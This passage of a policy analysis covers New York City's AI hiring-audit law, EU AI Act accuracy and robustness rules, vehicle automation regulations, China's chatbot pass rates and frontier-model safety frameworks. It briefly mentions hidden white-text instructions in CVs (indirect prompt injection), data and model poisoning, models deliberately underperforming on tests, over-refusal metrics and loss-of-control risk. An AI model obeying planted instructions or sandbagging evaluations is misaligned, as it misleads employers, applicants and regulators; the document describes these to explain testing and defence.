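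These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may have hidden the audit on its website, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. Coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score, and outsiders can't see that. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied when the team wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

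The later search by Gerchick and colleagues took six researchers hundreds of hours. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool used for one type of job. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may be outside the law's scope.

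Some employers seem to have withheld bad results. In related interviews, several auditors said some of their clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer in the Cornell team's wider search had taken down an audit that contained ratios below 0.8.

An employer has a financial reason not to publish an audit with poor results. Wright and colleagues calculate that it would owe at most $547,500 a year in fines. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a discrimination case, which would be much more expensive.

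Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. Much of the difference arises because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and each audit has 23 ratios, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio, assuming the low ratios are spread at random. Neither study's figure describes hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have reason not to publish them.

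### Pooled, invented and missing data

An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on it if it contributed its own data, however little, or has never used the tool before. This helps small employers, whose own numbers would be too unreliable, but pooling can also hide discrimination:

| Employer | Invited from A | Invited from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
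| First | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 (B is worse off) |
| Second | 300 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.75 (A is worse off) |
| Combined | 600 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Both employers could post the combined ratio of 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They also found identical results in audits posted by different companies.

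If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. About 16% of the reports were based on test data. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually come out roughly equal for every group, so these audits don't measure how the tool treats applicants.

Missing information about race or sex is a more common problem. Applicants in the United States can usually decline to state either, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several audits, these people far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of the ratios.

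Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing race data could change the published ratio. Suppose an employer invited 200 of the 1,000 applicants known to be in group B, or 20%, and the highest rate for any group was 22%. The published ratio would be 0.91. Another 500 applicants did not state their race. If they were all in B and the employer rejected them all, B's rate would be 200 out of 1,500, or 13.3%, and the ratio would be 0.61. If the employer instead invited them all, B's rate would be 46.7%, more than twice the 22%.

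When the researchers did this for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing information are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of these applicants the employer had invited, but the law doesn't require it.

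At least one impact ratio was above 1 in 54% of the audits, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. Most of these came from one auditing firm, which combined data in a way that sometimes kept it from comparing groups with the one that had the highest rate.

### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP, which normally handles matters such as consumer fraud and workplace rights, relies mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that few complaints had arrived. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. She described its approach as "education-first".

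A lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying. To complain, an applicant has to know that a tool scored her, that the employer gave it enough weight for the law to apply, and that an audit or notice is missing. Without the notice, she often has no way to learn that the tool was used.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's general helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

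The Comptroller also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The comparison does not cover employers that had published no audit.

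DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their employer, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. DCWP promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and check that employers renew them each year. But it declined to take the steps most likely to reach employers that publish nothing: studying why it gets so few complaints, looking for violations that nobody has reported, and fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

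Enforcement may be about to change. A new DCWP commissioner, Sam Levine, took over around the start of 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from another law firm, WilmerHale, describes more aggressive enforcement by the agency in general, with more money and staff. But no penalty under Local Law 144 or change to its rules seems to have followed by early December 2026.

The city may need to change the law for another reason. Local Law 144 uses the racial and sex categories that federal rules require employers to report to the EEOC, which has now voted to end that reporting. A court might well decide that the old categories still apply, but an employer could argue that there is nothing left to audit.

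### What the published audits are good for

Despite these failures, the law has made public information that employers and vendors previously had no duty to disclose. Most audits include the number of people in each group, so readers can judge whether a low ratio might be due to chance. Gerchick and colleagues combined the results into a public data set and found that every ratio below 0.8 involved race, or race and sex together. A provider that checked only for sex bias would probably have missed them.

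The law has also led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools for jobs in the city. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had done so but uses the tools elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others stopped even though nobody was enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools.

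It is harder to say whether applicants benefit when an employer stops using its tool. The recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased than the tool, and nobody has to publish an impact ratio for them. Wright and colleagues would require employers to report on the alternative too, which would also help applicants decide whether to request that alternative.

Several of the proposed fixes are simple. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and want the city to keep every audit on one public page. At present, an employer can erase last year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would make the law more like the AI Act, whose scope depends on what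 a system is for.

They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is arbitrary. Whether an employer with 100 applicants met a minimum of 0.8 would depend largely on chance, so the minimum would have to apply only to large samples or allow for random variation. It would also achieve little without the change in scope, because an employer whose tool fell below the minimum could still say the law doesn't cover it.

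## Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but mostly lets them decide what that level is. New York City takes much the same approach to bias, making employers publish a figure but setting no minimum.

### The three requirements

Article 15 doesn't define accuracy, but in practice it means how often, or how closely, a system's output matches the right answer. The provider chooses the metric and declares the result in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* is more specific about robustness and security. A robust system is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise when people or other systems interact with it. A secure system resists unauthorised outsiders who try to change its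 use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

The applicant-scoring tool is accurate if it gives the right score to an ordinary CV. It is robust if it still does so when the CV is a crooked scan with American dates. It is also secure, at least against one kind of attack, if an applicant can't raise the score by hiding instructions to the software in white text.

A provider whose tool keeps learning after sale must also deal with feedback loops. Suppose the tool gives low scores to people who took parental leave, so the employer hires few of them. If the tool then retrains on the people the employer hired, it may score later applicants who took leave even lower.

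Article 15 uses both "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" without explaining how they fit together. The first suggests that a provider can stop at a good enough level, and the second that it must keep improving for as long as it can. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) accepts that a law covering every kind of AI has to be general, but finds that robustness is still underspecified.

*Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the evidence of compliance into two lists. For the first, an inspector answers yes or no to whether the provider has documented its error rates, recorded its robustness tests and set up an alert for falling performance. A provider could pass all of these checks with a tool that is wrong 40% of the time. For the second, the inspector must judge whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use and whether the tests cover all the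 relevant scenarios.

Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing systems. Punzi and colleagues propose that providers of recruitment tools check for EU-approved benchmarks and justify any departure from them. They also ask providers to decide which thresholds would indicate an appropriate level.

### The draft standards

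The general standard on accuracy and robustness had disappeared from the July list of main drafts, but CEN-CENELEC now plans to split it into Part 4 of the prEN 18229 series, for accuracy, and Part 5, for robustness. Germany's standards institute opened its projects for these on 4 August 2026, so both parts are well behind the drafts on narrower subjects.

One of those narrower drafts, prEN 18281, covers only computer vision, meaning software that interprets images and video. It went out to enquiry in March 2026, and iTeh Standards lists publication for March 2027. In it, CEN-CENELEC defines about 40 ways to measure such a system and matches them to tasks such as finding objects or estimating depth. A system that checks 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a tumour, would be 98% accurate even if it never reported one. The draft requires users to correct for such imbalance, for example with balanced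 accuracy, which averages the success rates on scans with tumours (0%) and without them (100%) to give 50%.

Even when testers agree on a metric, they still have to choose a threshold. To decide whether software has detected a pedestrian, they compare the box it draws with the correct one and divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one is 30 pixels to the side, they share 7,000 of 13,000 pixels, or 0.54. That counts as a detection at the usual threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.6.

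The draft requires every calculation to be reproducible and gives typical ranges of results to help readers interpret a score, but its contents list has no clause on minimum scores. It says the metrics are "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and don't guarantee stable performance elsewhere. It refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness, but that is now the draft on transparency.

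The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went to enquiry in May 2026. It has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five threats that Article 15 names. The examples here are invented.

| Threat | Example for the applicant-scoring tool |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone slips hundreds of fake CVs with good ratings into the training data |
| Model poisoning | The provider builds on a free language model that someone has tampered with |
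| Adversarial examples | An applicant finds wording that raises the score without adding any experience |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider questions the tool until it reveals details of earlier applicants |
| Model flaws | Someone discovers that an empty date field counts as 40 years of experience |

CEN-CENELEC promises objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. The draft has a clause headed "acceptance criteria", but it is unlikely to contain detailed limits for each attack, because three other clauses and the next chapter begin on the same page. The draft also lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify the alternatives in the technical documentation.

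### Why a pass mark is hard to set

As with oversight measures, the JRC doubted that standards could prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they choose are appropriate and effective. Prescribing them in standards is difficult partly because the systems vary so much.

A tool's accuracy score depends on the test set as well as on the tool. Before its redesign, the applicant-scoring tool often misjudged applicants who had taken parental leave, but it was still 98% accurate because they made up only 6% of applicants. On a test set with 30% leave-takers, its accuracy would be 92%. If the pass mark were 95%, the provider could make the tool pass or fail by changing the mix of CVs. A regulator that sets a pass mark therefore also has to control the test set and keep it secret so that providers can't train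 on it.

Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight, and nobody can calculate it for the applicants a hiring tool rejects, because they never do the job.

A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring a tool to do at least as well as the people it assists. That needs data on how well those people perform, which employers rarely have, and agreement on which people to measure.

### A medical model outside its test data

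Distribution shift is a difference between the data a provider used to build and test a system and the data the system processes in use. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example of the damage it can do, although shift probably wasn't the only cause. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

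Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63.

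At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

The gap came partly from how each side defined success. Epic had used billing codes and doctors' actions to decide who had sepsis, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria and did not count warnings that came after the illness had begun. A model can look accurate if it flags sepsis based on antibiotics a doctor has already ordered. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

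Conditions can also change within the same hospitals. In a second study, the Michigan team found that daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nobody had changed the model, but its designers had never seen patients like these.

The share of a model's alerts that are correct can fall when a condition is less common, even if the model performs just as well on patients with the condition and on those without it. If sepsis were half as common as in Michigan, and the model flagged the same share of patients with sepsis and the same share without it, about 6% of its alerts would be correct instead of 12%.

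The applicant-scoring tool could have the same problem. Suppose the provider trained it on CVs from 2021, when a well-written summary was a fair sign of a careful applicant. By 2026, most applicants might have a language model write the summary, so good writing would be a very weak sign of care. The manual could still list the tool's accuracy as 98%.

Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection, stress testing and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately break parts of the system under realistic conditions, among their tests for robustness. Drift detection compares incoming data with the training data. It would detect that summaries had become longer, but somebody has to check a sample of the scores against the right answers to learn whether they had become less accurate.

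### Deliberate attacks

Researchers usually define robustness to small changes as follows. Let f(x) be the system's decision on an input x, d a measure of the distance between two inputs, and ε the largest change to allow for. The system is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Anyone can check this for a simple model. Suppose the tool awards ten points per year of experience and the employer invites everyone who scores at least 71. Changing the recorded experience by up to a month moves a score by at most 0.83 points. The decision is therefore robust to such a change for anyone who scores below 70.1 or above 71.9, but may not be for people in between.

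Modern models are too complicated for this kind of arithmetic. Specialists can sometimes prove robustness for a small ε, but testers usually search for a change that flips the decision. Even if they find none, a more skilled attacker might. The result depends on whether the testers can see inside the model or only send it inputs. The draft on cybersecurity has a clause on assumptions about what the attacker knows.

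The definition leaves out several things that matter to an applicant:

- **Correctness.** A tool that rejects everyone satisfies it perfectly. So does one that misses the payroll applicant's second job however she formats her CV.
- **Meaning.** "I managed the payroll" and "I never managed the payroll" are one word apart, and the tool ought to treat them differently. Two hundred words of invisible text are a large change by any count, but the recruiter sees no change at all.
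- **New situations.** The test covers inputs close to the ones the provider already has, so it reveals nothing about a kind of CV that didn't exist when the provider ran it.

Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to small changes. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Any driver could see the stickers and still recognize the stop sign, but an image classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 85% of video frames from a moving car.

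CEN-CENELEC's definition of an adversarial example has the same limits. It requires a "small" perturbation that causes "significantly different" behaviour, without quantifying either. But the draft defines hidden instructions separately, as indirect prompt injection, so a provider that follows it would have to consider the invisible text as well. This is probably better than trying to cover every attack with one mathematical definition.

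### How many tests a rare failure takes

Some failures are so harmful that even one in 1,000 is too many. If a system fails independently with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this gives 2,995, the roughly 3,000 tests the provider needed to rule out a parental leave penalty above that rate. Dividing three by the rate gives a convenient approximation. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about 4,750, and if two fail, to about 6,300.

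Such a test can also reject good systems. A tool that fails once in 2,000 cases has half the failure rate the limit allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. To pass reliably, a tool needs a failure rate far below the limit, or the provider has to run many more tests.

The tests must also be independent. A provider could write 100 CVs and use software to produce 30 variants of each, for 3,000 tests in total. But if the tool misreads one variant, it will probably misread others from the same CV. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants, the 3,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 190 independent ones, and the provider could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%.

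Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers. At the time, those drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

### Updates and ageing benchmarks

Test results describe one version of a system. Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is sensible for routine retraining, but it means that whether a later change requires a new assessment depends largely on how broadly the provider described its plans.

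An update can raise overall accuracy and still harm some people. Suppose the tool gets 200 of 10,000 applicants wrong. A new version corrects 150 of these errors but makes 100 new ones, so the total falls to 150 and accuracy rises from 98% to 98.5%. If the new errors all affect people with foreign degrees, the declared accuracy has improved, but the tool now makes mistakes about a group it previously assessed correctly. The provider would notice only if it ran both versions on the same CVs and looked at the cases where they disagree.

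Repeating the same test after every update makes it less informative, because developers start to fix the specific problems it covers. Public benchmarks for language models are known to have this problem. Their questions and answers are on the internet, where the next model's training data come from, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

Benchmark questions can also be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked a widely used benchmark of exam questions and estimated that 6.5% contained errors. A model that scored 97% would probably have reproduced some of those errors.

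Many benchmarks also don't measure what their names suggest, and most compare models without statistical tests. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used such tests. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities raise similar questions of validity. If a provider builds a hiring tool on a language model, the model's score on general knowledge or reasoning is weak evidence that the tool reads CVs correctly. The provider needs to test the tool on CVs, with new ones for each version, and to test it again whenever the model's maker changes the model.

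### A careful driver in numbers

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets performance requirements for systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane while the driver attends to something else but remains ready to take over. Wagner, a transport researcher at the German Aerospace Centre, equates these systems with level 3 on the usual scale of driving automation.

The UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, sets a general duty that the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex makes "preventable" more exact by modelling how a competent and careful driver would react. Another clause sets a fixed rule for cut-ins, where a slower car moves into the lane ahead.

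| | Careful driver in the annex | Fixed rule for cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The other car has drifted 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, after at least 0.72 s of visible sideways movement |
| Time before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to start braking | 0.35 s |
| Braking | Rises over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

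The fixed rule uses time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid the crash if the other car holds its speed and

TTC > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The first term is the time to collision a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed, and the second allows for the system's reaction.

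Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a car doing 64 km/h moves in front of it. The closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. The limit is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which at that closing speed is a gap of 11.8 metres. The gap shrinks by 3.5 metres before the automated car brakes and by 8.3 metres while it brakes. The system must therefore avoid a crash if the gap is 13 metres. The rule doesn't require this at 11 metres, though the system must still try to reduce the risk.

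The modelled careful driver would do slightly worse here. If the other car is 1.9 metres wide, the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the driver notices it about 0.7 seconds before its tyre reaches the rule's starting point. The driver then needs a gap of 13.7 metres, and with only 13 metres would hit the other car at about 12 km/h. The fixed rule is therefore stricter than the driver model in this case. Above a closing speed of about 75 km/h, the driver model is stricter because the modelled driver brakes harder.

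Under other clauses, the system must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the car in front at 60 km/h, which is 26.7 metres. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Its top speed is 130 km/h, but it may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

These numbers cover emergencies much better than ordinary good driving. A driver in the annex's basic model does nothing until the danger is clear and then brakes fully. A defensive driver eases off when a car in the next lane starts to drift, and may never need the brakes. The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour", but sets no numerical threshold for it. For situations outside the specific clauses, the original 2021 text, as Lexploria reproduces it, required the system to do at least as well as a competent and careful driver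 could. In the current version, UNECE accepts that a system may not avoid every collision in such situations, but forbids the system to switch itself off or unreasonably change its behaviour.

An inspector can test such a rule on a track without thousands of repetitions because braking follows the laws of physics. A car that stops comfortably with a gap of 12 metres will almost certainly stop with a gap of 15. An inspector can't generalise in this way about a tool that reads CVs, because it may read one correctly and misread a very similar one.

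### The newer rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for cars that drive themselves on any kind of road, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to different UN vehicle agreements.

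An autonomous driving system must still be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. But there is no longer a single formula for deciding whether a system meets that standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main instrument as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. At a UN session in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

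A proposed amendment to the guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a careful driver would do, taking national differences into account. It would not favor any method, so one manufacturer might simulate a driver's reactions while another compares crash statistics. Both could claim to have met the same standard, even though their results might be impossible to compare.

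That is a real loss, but a formula for every situation in a city would have been unworkable. A cut-in on a motorway involves two cars and a few speeds, but at a junction with a cyclist, a delivery van and a child on the pavement, the experts would first have to agree on what a careful driver does.

The new rules make up for some of this with outside checks. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and credible test environments, monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and fit equipment that records safety data. The rules also ban systems that modify themselves in real time, which removes one of the problems with updates. Article 15 sets a similarly open standard, but no outside body checks hiring tools before they are sold.

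### China's pass rates

China sets pass marks for public chatbots and other generative AI services. In February 2024 TC260, the country's committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document called TC260-003. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but providers of services to the public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard shows them what to test. The figures in the 2024 document are:

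| What the provider tests | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | At least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
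| Questions it should not refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

People, keyword filters and classification software each check the answers to risky questions, with the same pass mark for all three. The question bank must cover 31 risks in five groups. Eight of the risks concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or harming the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest concern commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

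The last two rows of the table complement each other. A service could reach 95% refusals by refusing everything, but it would then fail the test on questions it should answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by having the service refuse every political question.

The samples are large enough to give fairly stable results. A service whose true refusal rate on forbidden questions is only 93% would have about a one in ten chance of passing a test with 300 of them. But the average can hide a complete failure on one risk, because the bank needs only 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. If a bank of 2,000 has 50 questions on discrimination by sex, a service that gets them all wrong loses 2.5 percentage points, and one that fails three such risks completely could still score 92.5%.

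A service that scores 90% may handle fewer than 90% of risky conversations well, because the provider writes the question bank and its questions may be easier than the ones users think of. The pass rates also don't measure how the service responds to someone who deliberately tries to get around its limits. If a service received 1,000 risky questions a day and performed exactly at the 90% pass mark, it would give 100 unacceptable answers.

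The test mainly measures how closely a service follows a state-defined content list. That list combines aims most countries share, such as preventing discrimination, with political censorship, and a single pass rate covers both. A truthful answer about a forbidden subject counts as a failure. The numbers are precise, but they don't measure accuracy in the ordinary sense, and only a small part of the list concerns whether answers are correct.

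### Where a number is possible

Regulation 157 could use numbers because collisions are easy to identify, the drafters agreed to compare the system with a careful driver, and the system works only on motorways. When the UN moved on to cars that drive anywhere, only the first two conditions still held, and the UN replaced the formula with a safety case.

China's standard covers a very wide range of conversations. An authority decides which answers are unacceptable, whether or not providers and users agree. A democratic government could set pass marks for chatbots in the same way, but it would have to defend its list of unacceptable answers in public and in court, and for many items on the list, people would disagree about whether a given answer broke the rule.

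By these tests, a regulator could set a pass mark for the part of the applicant-scoring tool that finds the jobs on a CV. Its results are easy to check, a careful clerk is an obvious comparison, and the task is narrow. The regulator could require the tool to miss no more than one job in 1,000 on a secret set of CVs that includes scans, career gaps and foreign formats. That rule would have protected the payroll applicant, but it wouldn't show whether four years of payroll experience should be worth 74 points, because nobody has agreed what the right score is.

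## Safety frameworks for the most capable models

The language model that a hiring tool uses to find the jobs on a CV may also write software, answer medical questions and act as an agent on the internet, so its developer can't list every use in advance. Governments therefore base their rules for the most capable models on the worst harm those models might cause. The developer has to look for severe risks, decide how much risk it will accept, and set this out in a document usually called a safety framework.

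### Who the rules cover

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread damage, for example to public health or security. Because this risk is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

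By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion word fragments, it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, though it would probably behave much the same.

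The threshold becomes outdated as developers get more computing power, because it then covers models that are no longer among the most advanced. The experts who drafted the EU's code for these models assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be covered, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold only "when necessary".

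*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a year on the low estimate and 1.7 × 10²³ on the high one. Developers can also stay below the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes these four techniques from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. It compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches duties to computation after training.

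A higher compute threshold would exempt ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and a lower threshold would do the reverse. The code's drafters suggested exploring thresholds based on capabilities, among other things. However, a developer can estimate computation before training but must build the model to find out what it can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for firms.

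California and New York set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold doesn't weaken as training methods improve, and it exempts universities and small firms from those duties. But it would also exempt a laboratory with billions in investment that had trained a dangerous model and not yet sold anything.

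### From a list of risks to a decision

The EU's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it protects a firm less than a harmonised standard would. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused and must comply with the Act in some other way.

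A provider starts by identifying risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

It must also search for other systemic risks and write scenarios for each. The Code gives discrimination as an example, but a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Even much older models can misjudge a CV, so the Code would probably not help the payroll applicant.

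Next, the provider tests the model. Its testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the skill and resources of a realistic attacker, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of these evaluations. Independent outside testers must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the provider searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

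The provider compares the results with the risk tiers it set in its framework. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The provider must also leave a safety margin for testing errors, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

Suppose a provider worries that a criminal group could use its model to break into company networks. It writes 40 test tasks and decides that a model reaches the next tier if it solves half of them. With one attempt per task, the model solves 17, or 42.5%. That is below the threshold, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 58%, which includes 50%. With ten attempts per task, the model solves 24, or 60%. Criminals can try ten times, so the provider should use the second figure. Before release, it would then need the safeguards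 planned for that tier, such as restricting access to vetted users.

But the provider also chose the tasks and the tier. If it had set the tier at 70%, the same model would be 10 points below it, and the provider could argue that this was enough of a margin. The Code requires the provider to justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but gives no figure. As in ordinary product safety, the provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It may even express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate".

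If the provider judges the risks acceptable, it can proceed without prior approval from the AI Office. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provider explains its decision in a report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons would no longer hold.

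The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so poor monitoring may delay the report.

### Who is responsible inside the firm

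A framework can contain good rules that nobody has the job of enforcing. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore divides responsibility into four parts. The last column lists jobs the Code gives as examples.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to incidents | The head of research or of product |
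| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk assessments and monitoring the process | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A chief audit executive |

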